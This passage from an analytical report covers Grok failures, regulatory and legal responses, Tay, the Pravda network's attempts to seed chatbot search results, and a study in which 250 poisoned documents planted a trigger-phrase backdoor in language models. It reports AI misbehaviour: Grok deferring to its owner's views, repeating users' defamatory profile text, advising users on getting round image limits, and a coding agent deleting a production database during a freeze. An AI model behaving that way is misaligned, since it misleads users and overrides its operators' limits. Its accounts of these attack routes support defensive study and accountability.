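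The index is also open to criticism. People disagree about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic, and the overall score depends on where the ADL draws that line. A model loses marks for summarising a hateful document without objecting to it, although some users would want a summary without objections. The score measures how well a model detects and counters bias, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic. The ADL imitated average users and deliberately left out bad actors, whereas many of the people talking to Grok on 8 July were trying to provoke it. The ADL also warns that its results "capture a moment in time".

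A later ADL study found that a chatbot's safety in one language is a poor guide to its safety in another. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* describes the study, which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the war with Iran. The ADL asked them eight questions in English and Persian and collected 800 answers. Every chatbot rejected antisemitic claims less reliably in Persian than in English. When the question used a derogatory Persian word meaning "Jewlike", the Persian answers mostly treated it as ordinary political science.

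That study is small, with about 25 answers from each chatbot to each question across both languages, and some of its questions mix antisemitism with disputed politics. Grok's sources included X accounts, among them those of a *Star Trek* fan and someone apparently impersonating the Ayatollah, so Grok can take in bad material through its searches even with a perfect system prompt.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

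Within days, Grok's use of search caused another fault. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The visible reasoning showed that Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

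The system prompt did not explain why Grok looked for its owner's opinion, and it instructed Grok to search for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that the model had learned who owned xAI and searched for the owner's opinion when asked for its own. Two observations supported this guess. When he changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user's Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". The problem seemed to start when users asked what Grok itself thought.

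xAI confirmed the guess on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as a product of xAI it should find out what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. A second fault worked in a similar way. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The posts of 8 July had become source material for a newer model, a week after xAI removed the instructions it blamed for them.

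xAI changed the prompts to address both faults. Willison (2025) quotes the new line about opinions, which told Grok to base its responses on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". xAI later added "even when asked" to its instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Within a week, it had also promised to fix the model, thereby accepting that the model was partly responsible for Grok 4's behaviour. It continued to deny that the model was partly responsible for the posts of 8 July.

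### What the authorities did

Turkey acted first, for reasons that had little to do with antisemitism. On 9 July an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, and prosecutors opened an investigation, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes the law professor Yaman Akdeniz, who told Reuters that the order covered about 50 posts. The order did not block the whole chatbot.

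The same day, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission for an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Grok had insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk (Reuters, *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*, 2025). The Commission opened an investigation into Grok more than six months later, on 26 January 2026. By then Grok had also produced sexualised images of women and children, and *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) presents those images as what prompted the investigation.

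Members of the US Congress responded mostly with letters. Lim replied to the July letter from House members, and Representative Tom Suozzi, who helped lead that letter, called the reply thorough. In their letter of 21 July, members of both houses set a deadline of 11 August. They asked what tests xAI had run before the May and July updates, whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism, and which of the checks promised in May the company had introduced. Such letters can embarrass a company, but they do not compel it to produce logs or test results.

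xAI kept its government business after the posts. Within days, the Pentagon announced a contract worth $200 million for a version of Grok. Jewish Democrats in the House asked whether Musk could alter that version's answers on his own. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised concerns about xAI's access to sensitive government data, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025). In 2026, another group of Democratic senators objected to the Pentagon's decision to use Grok on its networks.

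France has gone furthest in its response to Grok, though over a different post. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X's algorithm, and they added the post to that case and said they would examine how the AI worked, according to The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*. Grok later retracted the claim, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*.

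Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino for interviews on 20 April, but neither came. Yaccarino had resigned as X's chief executive the day after the MechaHitler posts. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI, X Corp and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation. X has denied any wrongdoing, and Musk called the February search a "political attack".

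*Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the prosecutor's list of suspected offences, which includes contesting crimes against humanity through Grok and offences involving child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and personal data. The judges could demand the kind of internal records that xAI has never published. But nothing on the list plainly covers Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025.

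## Harmful material planted by outsiders, from Tay to Grok

When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, it was replying in hostile threads written by X users, but xAI had instructed it to match their tone. In other incidents, outsiders wrote most or all of the harmful text. They did not need the inside access that xAI blamed for Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, because chatbots routinely process text by strangers. That text can enter the chatbot's context directly, appear on a web page that the chatbot finds in a search, or end up in a model's training data. The route affects how long the damage lasts and who can stop it.

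| Where the text ends up | How long it affects answers | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Live context | While it is in the context, often for one reply | Its author, the platform, or the developer, by no longer giving that text to the model |
| Pages found by search | While the page is online and the search tool returns it | The publisher, the search engine, or the developer, by blocking the site |
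| Training data | As long as the model is in use, and perhaps in its successors | Only the developer, by filtering the data and retraining |

Harmful text that reaches a chatbot by one route can also reach it later by another. Grok's "MechaHitler" replies became a meme on the web, where Grok 4 found them.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, some praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson at first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He still described a coordinated attack, but admitted a "critical oversight" and took "full responsibility" for not foreseeing it.

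Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) reports that users could tell Tay to repeat a message, and it would post their words as its own. Repetition can't explain all of Tay's offensive output, because eWeek reports that Tay went on to generate offensive conversations itself. Microsoft had advertised that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. If Tay was learning from their messages, the abuse could have affected its later conversations. Lee wrote only that AI systems "feed off" good and bad interactions, which doesn't show how much Tay copied and how much it learned.

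Microsoft had filtered Tay's material, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Those tests seem to have been designed for friendly users. Microsoft also had an encouraging precedent in XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had some 40 million users. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes the debate that followed over whether Tay's creators should have anticipated the abuse.

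### Text in Grok's live context

On Tuesday 11 August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk of watching child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. Users had written these statements in their own X profiles and then got Grok to repeat them in public replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026). The posts soon disappeared and some of the accounts were banned, but screenshots kept circulating.

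Neither xAI nor Musk issued a formal statement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* notes that the only postmortem was generated by Grok and described the episode as a "prompt-injection glitch". Anyone could check that explanation by comparing the replies with the profiles, and the wording matched.

The term "prompt injection" fits less well, because the instruction came from users who openly asked for the profile text, not from the text itself. Training Grok to ignore commands hidden in other people's text would probably not have prevented these posts. A check on the finished reply might have, since a call to kill a named person is dangerous no matter who wrote it first. But such a check might also stop Grok from quoting a threat to condemn it.

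xAI had earlier warnings about text that users control. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a security researcher who reported several problems with prompt injection to the company in 2024. The researcher answered xAI's questions for weeks, and xAI closed every report as "Informational". At the time, Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. The reports don't show that xAI knew about this particular weakness, but it did know that text written by strangers could steer Grok.

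### Pages planted where chatbots search

Planted web pages can affect anyone who asks a chatbot about a subject, including people who have never seen the pages. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. It republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

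The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, far more than its readership seems to justify. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles on the network's German site and concluded that they primarily target chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls this tactic *LLM grooming*. However, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the people who coined the term, refers only to a "potential intent".

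In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* points out that NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each chatbot. Alongside the audit, NewsGuard launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

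A second audit, in April 2025, found much less support for false claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

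Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for a famous falsehood finds fact-checks, but if only Pravda sites mention some invented detail, it finds Pravda sites. Each question received 32 answers, so the citation rate for each kind of question works out as follows:

| Kind of question | Answers | Citing a Pravda site | Rate |
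|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report (5 questions) | 160 | 14 | 8.8% |
| Narrow claims matched to Pravda stories (5 questions) | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

The overall figure of 8% therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. If the audit had used only the first kind, it would have found no citations. NewsGuard started from claims that the network had spread, so its 33.5% shows how chatbots respond to the network's own material, not how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, since few of them ask such questions.

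Still, the mix of questions can't account for the whole gap between 33.5% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers in the second audit had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been

$$\frac{21}{160} \approx 13\%.$$

The rest of the gap could come from the choice and wording of the claims or from the other chatbots NewsGuard tested. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. They also accuse it of counting claims as repeated even when the chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. That second criticism is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's results, which put such answers in a separate category.

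A data void can also close. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an informal test of two of NewsGuard's questions in November 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims in both questions false and linked to fact-checks. In *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report that one of these claims, that Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, had already drawn no Pravda citations in April.

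In NDR's 2026 test, chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 queries, close to the 8% found in the second audit. With so few queries, though, the true rate could be from about 2% to 21%. NDR's journalists also warn that the network uses Wikipedia to spread its material. If a chatbot cites a Wikipedia article that relies on a Pravda site, that citation would not be included in a count of Pravda citations.

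A chatbot's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Centrum.cz describes a test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, who asked chatbots seven questions about well-known Russian narratives. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% correctly and never openly endorsed propaganda, though they sometimes presented facts as a dispute between two sides. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers, presumably two of seven. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers. It also generated a true answer about the Bucha massacre but replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it, which suggests a filter at Yandex rather than material planted by outsiders.

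Grooming and data voids can both explain why chatbots cite Pravda pages, although Alyukov and colleagues treat them as competing explanations. They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda citations would appear across all kinds of questions, and that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects instead of mass-translating everything. However, planted pages would succeed first where there is little competition, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without aiming at them. The evidence fits a network that may well be trying to influence chatbots but mostly fails.

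The European Union sanctioned the network's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025, but the network's German site was still publishing about 100 articles a day in June 2026. A chatbot's developer can act faster by excluding the known domains from search, which requires no retraining. This would not block new domains or copies of the articles on other sites.

### What 250 poisoned documents can do

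In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. Once a model has been trained on those documents, blocking the site or deleting the original pages does not change the model's weights.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour in a model. Roughly the same number worked on models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

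The researchers' documents contained a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The trained models produced gibberish when they encountered the phrase and otherwise behaved normally. Centrum.cz summarises this result as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, but the researchers planted something much simpler than information.

A belief is harder to plant than a trigger phrase because other documents contradict it. If a trigger phrase occurs only in the 250 poisoned documents, everything the model learns about that phrase comes from the attacker. But suppose the 250 documents claim that a certain vaccine contains microchips, while 50,000 others discuss the claim and reject it. The planted documents make up about 0.5% of the text on the subject, so training pushes the model much more strongly towards predicting the rejection.

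The experiment does not rule out implanting a belief on a subject that hardly anyone else has written about. An invented accusation against a local official, for example, is more like a trigger phrase than a famous conspiracy theory. The result is also weak evidence about finished chatbots, because developers train them further to give accurate answers and the models in the experiment were small compared with current products.

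### How often there is an attacker

Research on attacks can give a misleading impression of what usually goes wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compiles 199 incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands or sending payments. In 89 of them, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product, and 76 of those attacks were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in real use, of which 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections.

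In a typical case, an agent does what its task seems to require and misses an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, although no one had attacked the agent.

These figures cover agents, whereas Tay and Grok's reply bot mainly write messages. Only five of the 199 incidents involved customer-facing agents, against 67 involving coding agents. A chatbot on X is also exposed to far more people who want to provoke it than a coding agent is. The catalogue contains only reported incidents, and people notice a missing database sooner than a subtly planted falsehood. Language models also did most of the labelling, although in 66 of the 72 cases a second, blind round agreed with the first on whether there was an attacker. The figure of 62 in 72 is therefore not a base rate for chatbots, but it is still a good reason to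 ask for evidence when a company blames an attacker.

### When manipulation excuses the developer

Manipulation by users does not necessarily excuse the developer, as Lee accepted in Tay's case. The excuse is stronger when the attack is new or takes real effort. In 2016, Microsoft had some grounds to say that it had little experience of a public chatbot under attack on Twitter. By August 2026, xAI could learn from Tay, the 2024 reports and its own problems on X, and a line in a profile was enough to defeat Grok's safeguards.

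Blame also depends on who publishes the output. If someone spends an hour in private getting a chatbot to write a slur and then posts a screenshot, most of the blame belongs to that person. Grok publishes its own replies, so they reach people who didn't ask for them, including some of the people they target. Mint's *Elon Musk’s X probes ‘racist, hate-filled’ content generated by Grok AI chatbot* reports that in March 2026 users asked Grok for "vulgar" remarks and received abuse of Hindus and Muslims. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. The UK government responded that the Online Safety Act requires AI services that let users share content to prevent illegal material. X removed the posts that Sky News had flagged but gave no sign of changing its policies.

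Planted web pages call for a different excuse, because the user may have asked an innocent question. A developer that lets its chatbot search the open web can't vet every page in advance, so a first failure on an obscure subject is forgivable. But NewsGuard's March 2025 report gave developers good reason to check how their chatbots handled the Pravda sites, so it is harder to excuse a developer whose chatbot still cites them without a warning.

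Models also differ in how well they resist planted instructions. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated incidents in simulation and tested five current models on them. When the cause was an instruction in untrusted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 28%. Both models received the same attack text, so a developer whose model does badly on such a test can't blame only the attacker.

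The same method could test whether outsiders' text caused a particular incident. Each simulation has a matched control in which neutral text of equal length replaces the planted text. The effect of the planted text is then

$$\Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{planted text}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{neutral text}].$$

If a chatbot often produces harmful outputs even without material planted by outsiders, its developer can't use them as an excuse. A much higher rate of harmful outputs with the planted material would support a developer that blames outsiders, but the developer would still have to explain why its safeguards let the harm through.

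## Grok's sexualised images of real people

On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok. They could ask the chatbot to put a stranger in a bikini, and it would post the result publicly. Over the next eleven days, by one estimate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images, most of them of women and some apparently of children.

xAI had blamed the "white genocide" replies on an unauthorised edit and the antisemitic posts on retired instructions. It blamed these images on users who had broken its terms of service. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued the company, alleging that it had chosen to leave out safeguards that other developers use. xAI does not deny that Grok made such images, and has itself sued people for making them. The dispute is over whether users exploited a fault or used the product much as xAI had designed it. (SpaceX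 bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.)

### From "spicy" mode to the restrictions

Sexual content had been part of Grok's appeal for months. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy" mode, which TechSpot says was designed to produce adult material. A coalition of consumer and privacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of all 50 states to investigate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*, the groups warned of blackmail and of fake nudes of celebrities and private citizens. They objected mainly to nude videos made from AI-generated pictures, which does not exactly match the December feature, but xAI had still been publicly warned that people would use its image tools against real individuals.

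Complaints about the editing feature began within days. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from the Grok account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The model normally generates the account's posts, so this apparent admission may not reflect anything that people at xAI had concluded.

Musk at first joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and replying "perfect" to the result (Masnick and Bode, *Grok stories*). As more reports about children appeared, he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences.

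On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives 8 January, perhaps because of time zones.) Futurism (2026) points out that subscribers could still undress people, and that Grok's website still did so for free. On 14 January X blocked edits that undress people, but the standalone Grok app could reportedly still make them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

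xAI also said in mid-January that it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". On that wording, the same request could fail in one country and succeed in another. In early February Reuters found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people, even when users warned it that the subjects had not consented, as NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* recalls.

### Counting the images

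The figure of 3 million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a British non-profit organisation, drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated on X between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI tools, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Each image in the sample represented about 231 on X, which gives

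$$12{,}995 \times 231.07 \approx 3{,}003{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 101 \times 231.07 \approx 23{,}300.$$

The first estimate is precise as far as sampling goes. At the usual 95% level, the luck of the draw would change it by only about 30,000 in either direction. The second is much rougher, because it depends on only 101 images. A count like this typically varies by about its square root, so a 95% range is roughly

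$$101 \pm 2\sqrt{101} \approx 81 \text{ to } 121,$$

or between 19,000 and 28,000 images on X.

These ranges do not account for classification errors, which a larger sample would not fix. Whether an image is sexualised is partly subjective, and an AI-generated body may give few clues to a person's age. The Center also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that it therefore could not tell which images were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. This study alone cannot establish how many of the images were non-consensual.

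Later writers have sometimes overstated the Center's result. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites it for "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, and the Center counted sexualised images of people who looked under 18. Whether each image was illegal depends on its content and the country's law.

Other researchers counted different things over different periods. The New York Times (2026) looked only for sexualised images of women and called its estimate conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used the broader category of people in "minimal attire", which could include an ordinary beach photo. TechSpot reports a calculation by the researcher Genevieve Oh, and Indicator reports an estimate from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated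 content.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Posts with sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |
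| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | About one a minute |

The Center's total averages 190 images a minute, so the rates vary enormously. However, Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual, and only in the stream it watched. The percentages are closer together. Even the lowest, which leaves out men and children, means sexualised pictures were a main use of the feature.

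AI Forensics found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Comparing this with the Center's 0.5% is also misleading, because AI Forensics included 18-year-olds, counted pictures of young people whether or not they were sexualised, and used a Google model to judge ages.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok had created sexualised or exploitative images involving children before the restrictions, according to Digital Trends (2026). This counts only the cases that somebody found, so it is a minimum and does not contradict an estimate in the thousands. Some of the children were already known to the authorities as victims of abuse. Users had asked Grok to alter photographs of them, for example by putting a clothed child in lingerie. A random sample of 20,000 images could easily miss this repeated abuse of known victims.

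The Center's sample came from X, so it does not measure private use. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, linked sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 to the standalone app. Masnick and Bode quote a lawsuit alleging that a man in Wyoming made more than 7,000 images from one photograph of his stepdaughter, taken when she was 11. If that is true, he privately made almost a third as many images as the Center estimated for children on all of X.

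### Broken rules or missing safeguards

The company has consistently blamed users. An X spokesperson said in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it. On the day of the state suits, X's safety account wrote that people making explicit deepfakes had "deliberately" violated the terms of service, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. The company also said it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*.

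Those terms do forbid undressing real people and sexualising children. xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts by July and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. These reports suggest that xAI did not want customers to make such images. However, xAI suspends accounts after Grok has already made the images. The suit over the Wyoming images also disputes the quality of the reports, alleging that xAI sent the clearing house only the original photograph and did not respond when police asked for the thousands of generated ones.

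The phrase about bad actors finding ways to misuse Grok suits users who traded elaborate prompts to get past a block. It doesn't suit late December as well, when a plain request to put someone in a bikini was enough. Software can recognise such a request, and it can usually recognise a photograph of a person, but it can't determine from the photograph whether that person has agreed. xAI therefore had to either refuse these edits for everyone, which would disappoint people editing pictures of themselves, or allow them for everyone, which it did for the first two weeks.

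The edits count as a design choice if xAI knowingly permitted them. When the feature launched, xAI might have said truthfully that it had not expected people to use it this way, although the warnings about "spicy" mode make that harder to believe. By 9 January it could no longer say so, because Ofcom, the British media regulator, had asked X for an explanation on 5 January and the images were in the news worldwide. X still left the ability in place for subscribers. A subscription attaches payment details to an account, which may deter some users and help the police find others, and a fuller block followed five days later. But for those five days the company knowingly permitted edits that undressed adults.

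No public evidence shows that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to make sexualised images of children, and the company's rules prohibited them from the start. A failed or missing filter is a plausible explanation. But xAI needed that filter because it had decided to let users undress strangers in photographs, and some of those photographs were bound to show children.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

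Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that in January, long before any state sued, 35 attorneys general accused xAI of making certain behaviour "a feature, not a bug", although they acknowledged similar problems on other AI platforms. They also demanded that X let every user control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Such a setting would have let people refuse in advance, but it wouldn't protect someone whose photograph another person had uploaded.

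California went further on 16 January and sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon were the first states to go to court.

Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, alleges that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to a lagging product. As evidence of intent, he cites xAI's early promise that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject. He says most major developers built their systems so that they could not produce sexualised images. He also alleges that the January paywall "simply made that generation profitable".

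Virginia's complaint relies partly on Grok's instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Virginia took these instructions from the system prompts xAI had been publishing since the "white genocide" replies, although Anews calls them internal.

The lines have innocent uses, because eighteen-year-olds are teenagers, adults call one another girls, and a chatbot that treated either word as a sign of abuse would refuse many harmless requests. But in a tool that alters photographs of strangers, they favour making the image in doubtful cases. Somebody at xAI wrote them deliberately, so they are better evidence of a design choice than the marketing is. How much they affected the images can't be determined from the published text alone. That would require running the same editing requests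 with and without the lines, and Virginia would also have to establish that the published prompt was the one in use.

Virginia also alleges that X's statements in January about the new restrictions were false or misleading, because the standalone app and website could still produce the images. It alleges that the company was slow to respond when users openly shared prompts for evading the limits, and that Grok sometimes gave advice on getting around them.

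These claims matter because both states sued under consumer protection statutes. Virginia accuses the companies of "misrepresenting" that they had put safeguards in place and enforced them. To win on that claim, Virginia must show that the company misled consumers about the product's safety, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone at xAI wanted sexualised images. A court could therefore rule against xAI without settling most of the argument over fault and design.

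Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged conduct and an order against further violations. Oregon has made similar requests. Virginia left the number of violations to be decided at trial, and the total penalty will depend heavily on how the court counts them. For example, it would be $25,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a violation for each of a million misled Virginians.

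The two complaints draw heavily on news reports, so they add little new evidence about decisions inside xAI. If the cases reach the point where the parties must exchange documents, the states could ask what tests xAI ran before the launch and who approved the paywall. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. If so, the company may have released the feature without anyone considering what users would do with it. That would be different from both sabotage by users and a plan to profit from abuse.

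### Suits by victims, and by xAI against users

The first suits were private. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), a class action filed in California on 23 January alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it. The law firm Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) describes another, on behalf of children, that accuses xAI of knowingly designing and marketing the generator. More than a dozen individuals have also sued. In March, Baltimore became the largest city to sue, according to Stempel (2026). City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) seeks civil penalties and a court order under a local consumer protection ordinance, and the states later sought much the same under their own consumer protection laws. Claims that a chatbot is a defective product have progressed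 further in the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT.

xAI has gone to court too. In July 2026 it sued a user in Texas, alleging that he had manipulated Grok into making sexual images of other people, including children. Police had already arrested him. xAI relies on a clause in its terms that requires users to indemnify it, which means covering its losses, and it wants him to pay for the suits his alleged victims have brought against the company. By November it was suing at least two users.

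Masnick objects that xAI is suing a customer for using a tool "in a manner that you enabled the tool to work", after Musk had promoted the trend, although he has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do online. The suit is also of limited help to xAI's defence, because an indemnity determines who pays once a company owes money and does not show that the company's safeguards were adequate. Even then, xAI could recover only as much as the user can afford.

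The company's arguments about privacy in different courts are hard to reconcile. In Britain, the member of Parliament Jess Asato sued over sexualised images of her, and the company replied that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach anyone's right to privacy. In Texas, it accused a user of breaking a rule against violating people's privacy because he had made explicit images of them with Grok. British privacy law and an American contract can define privacy differently. Some pictures are also more obviously fake than others, but people used the December feature because the results looked real.

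### Ofcom's investigation

British and European regulators have less need to establish what xAI intended, because their laws require a platform to assess and reduce risks whether they come from a fault, a design choice or malicious users.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that Ofcom gave X until 9 January 2026 to explain how it was protecting British users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act three days after that deadline. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering material such as intimate image abuse, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the possible penalties as a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater,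 and in the most serious cases a court order blocking the site.

On 14 October Ofcom announced its first finding, which it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Under certain conditions, accounts whose owners had not proved their age could see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had complied.

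The remaining investigation concerns illegal content, including how X assessed the risk and handled users' reports. Ofcom had not found X in breach on that question. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026.

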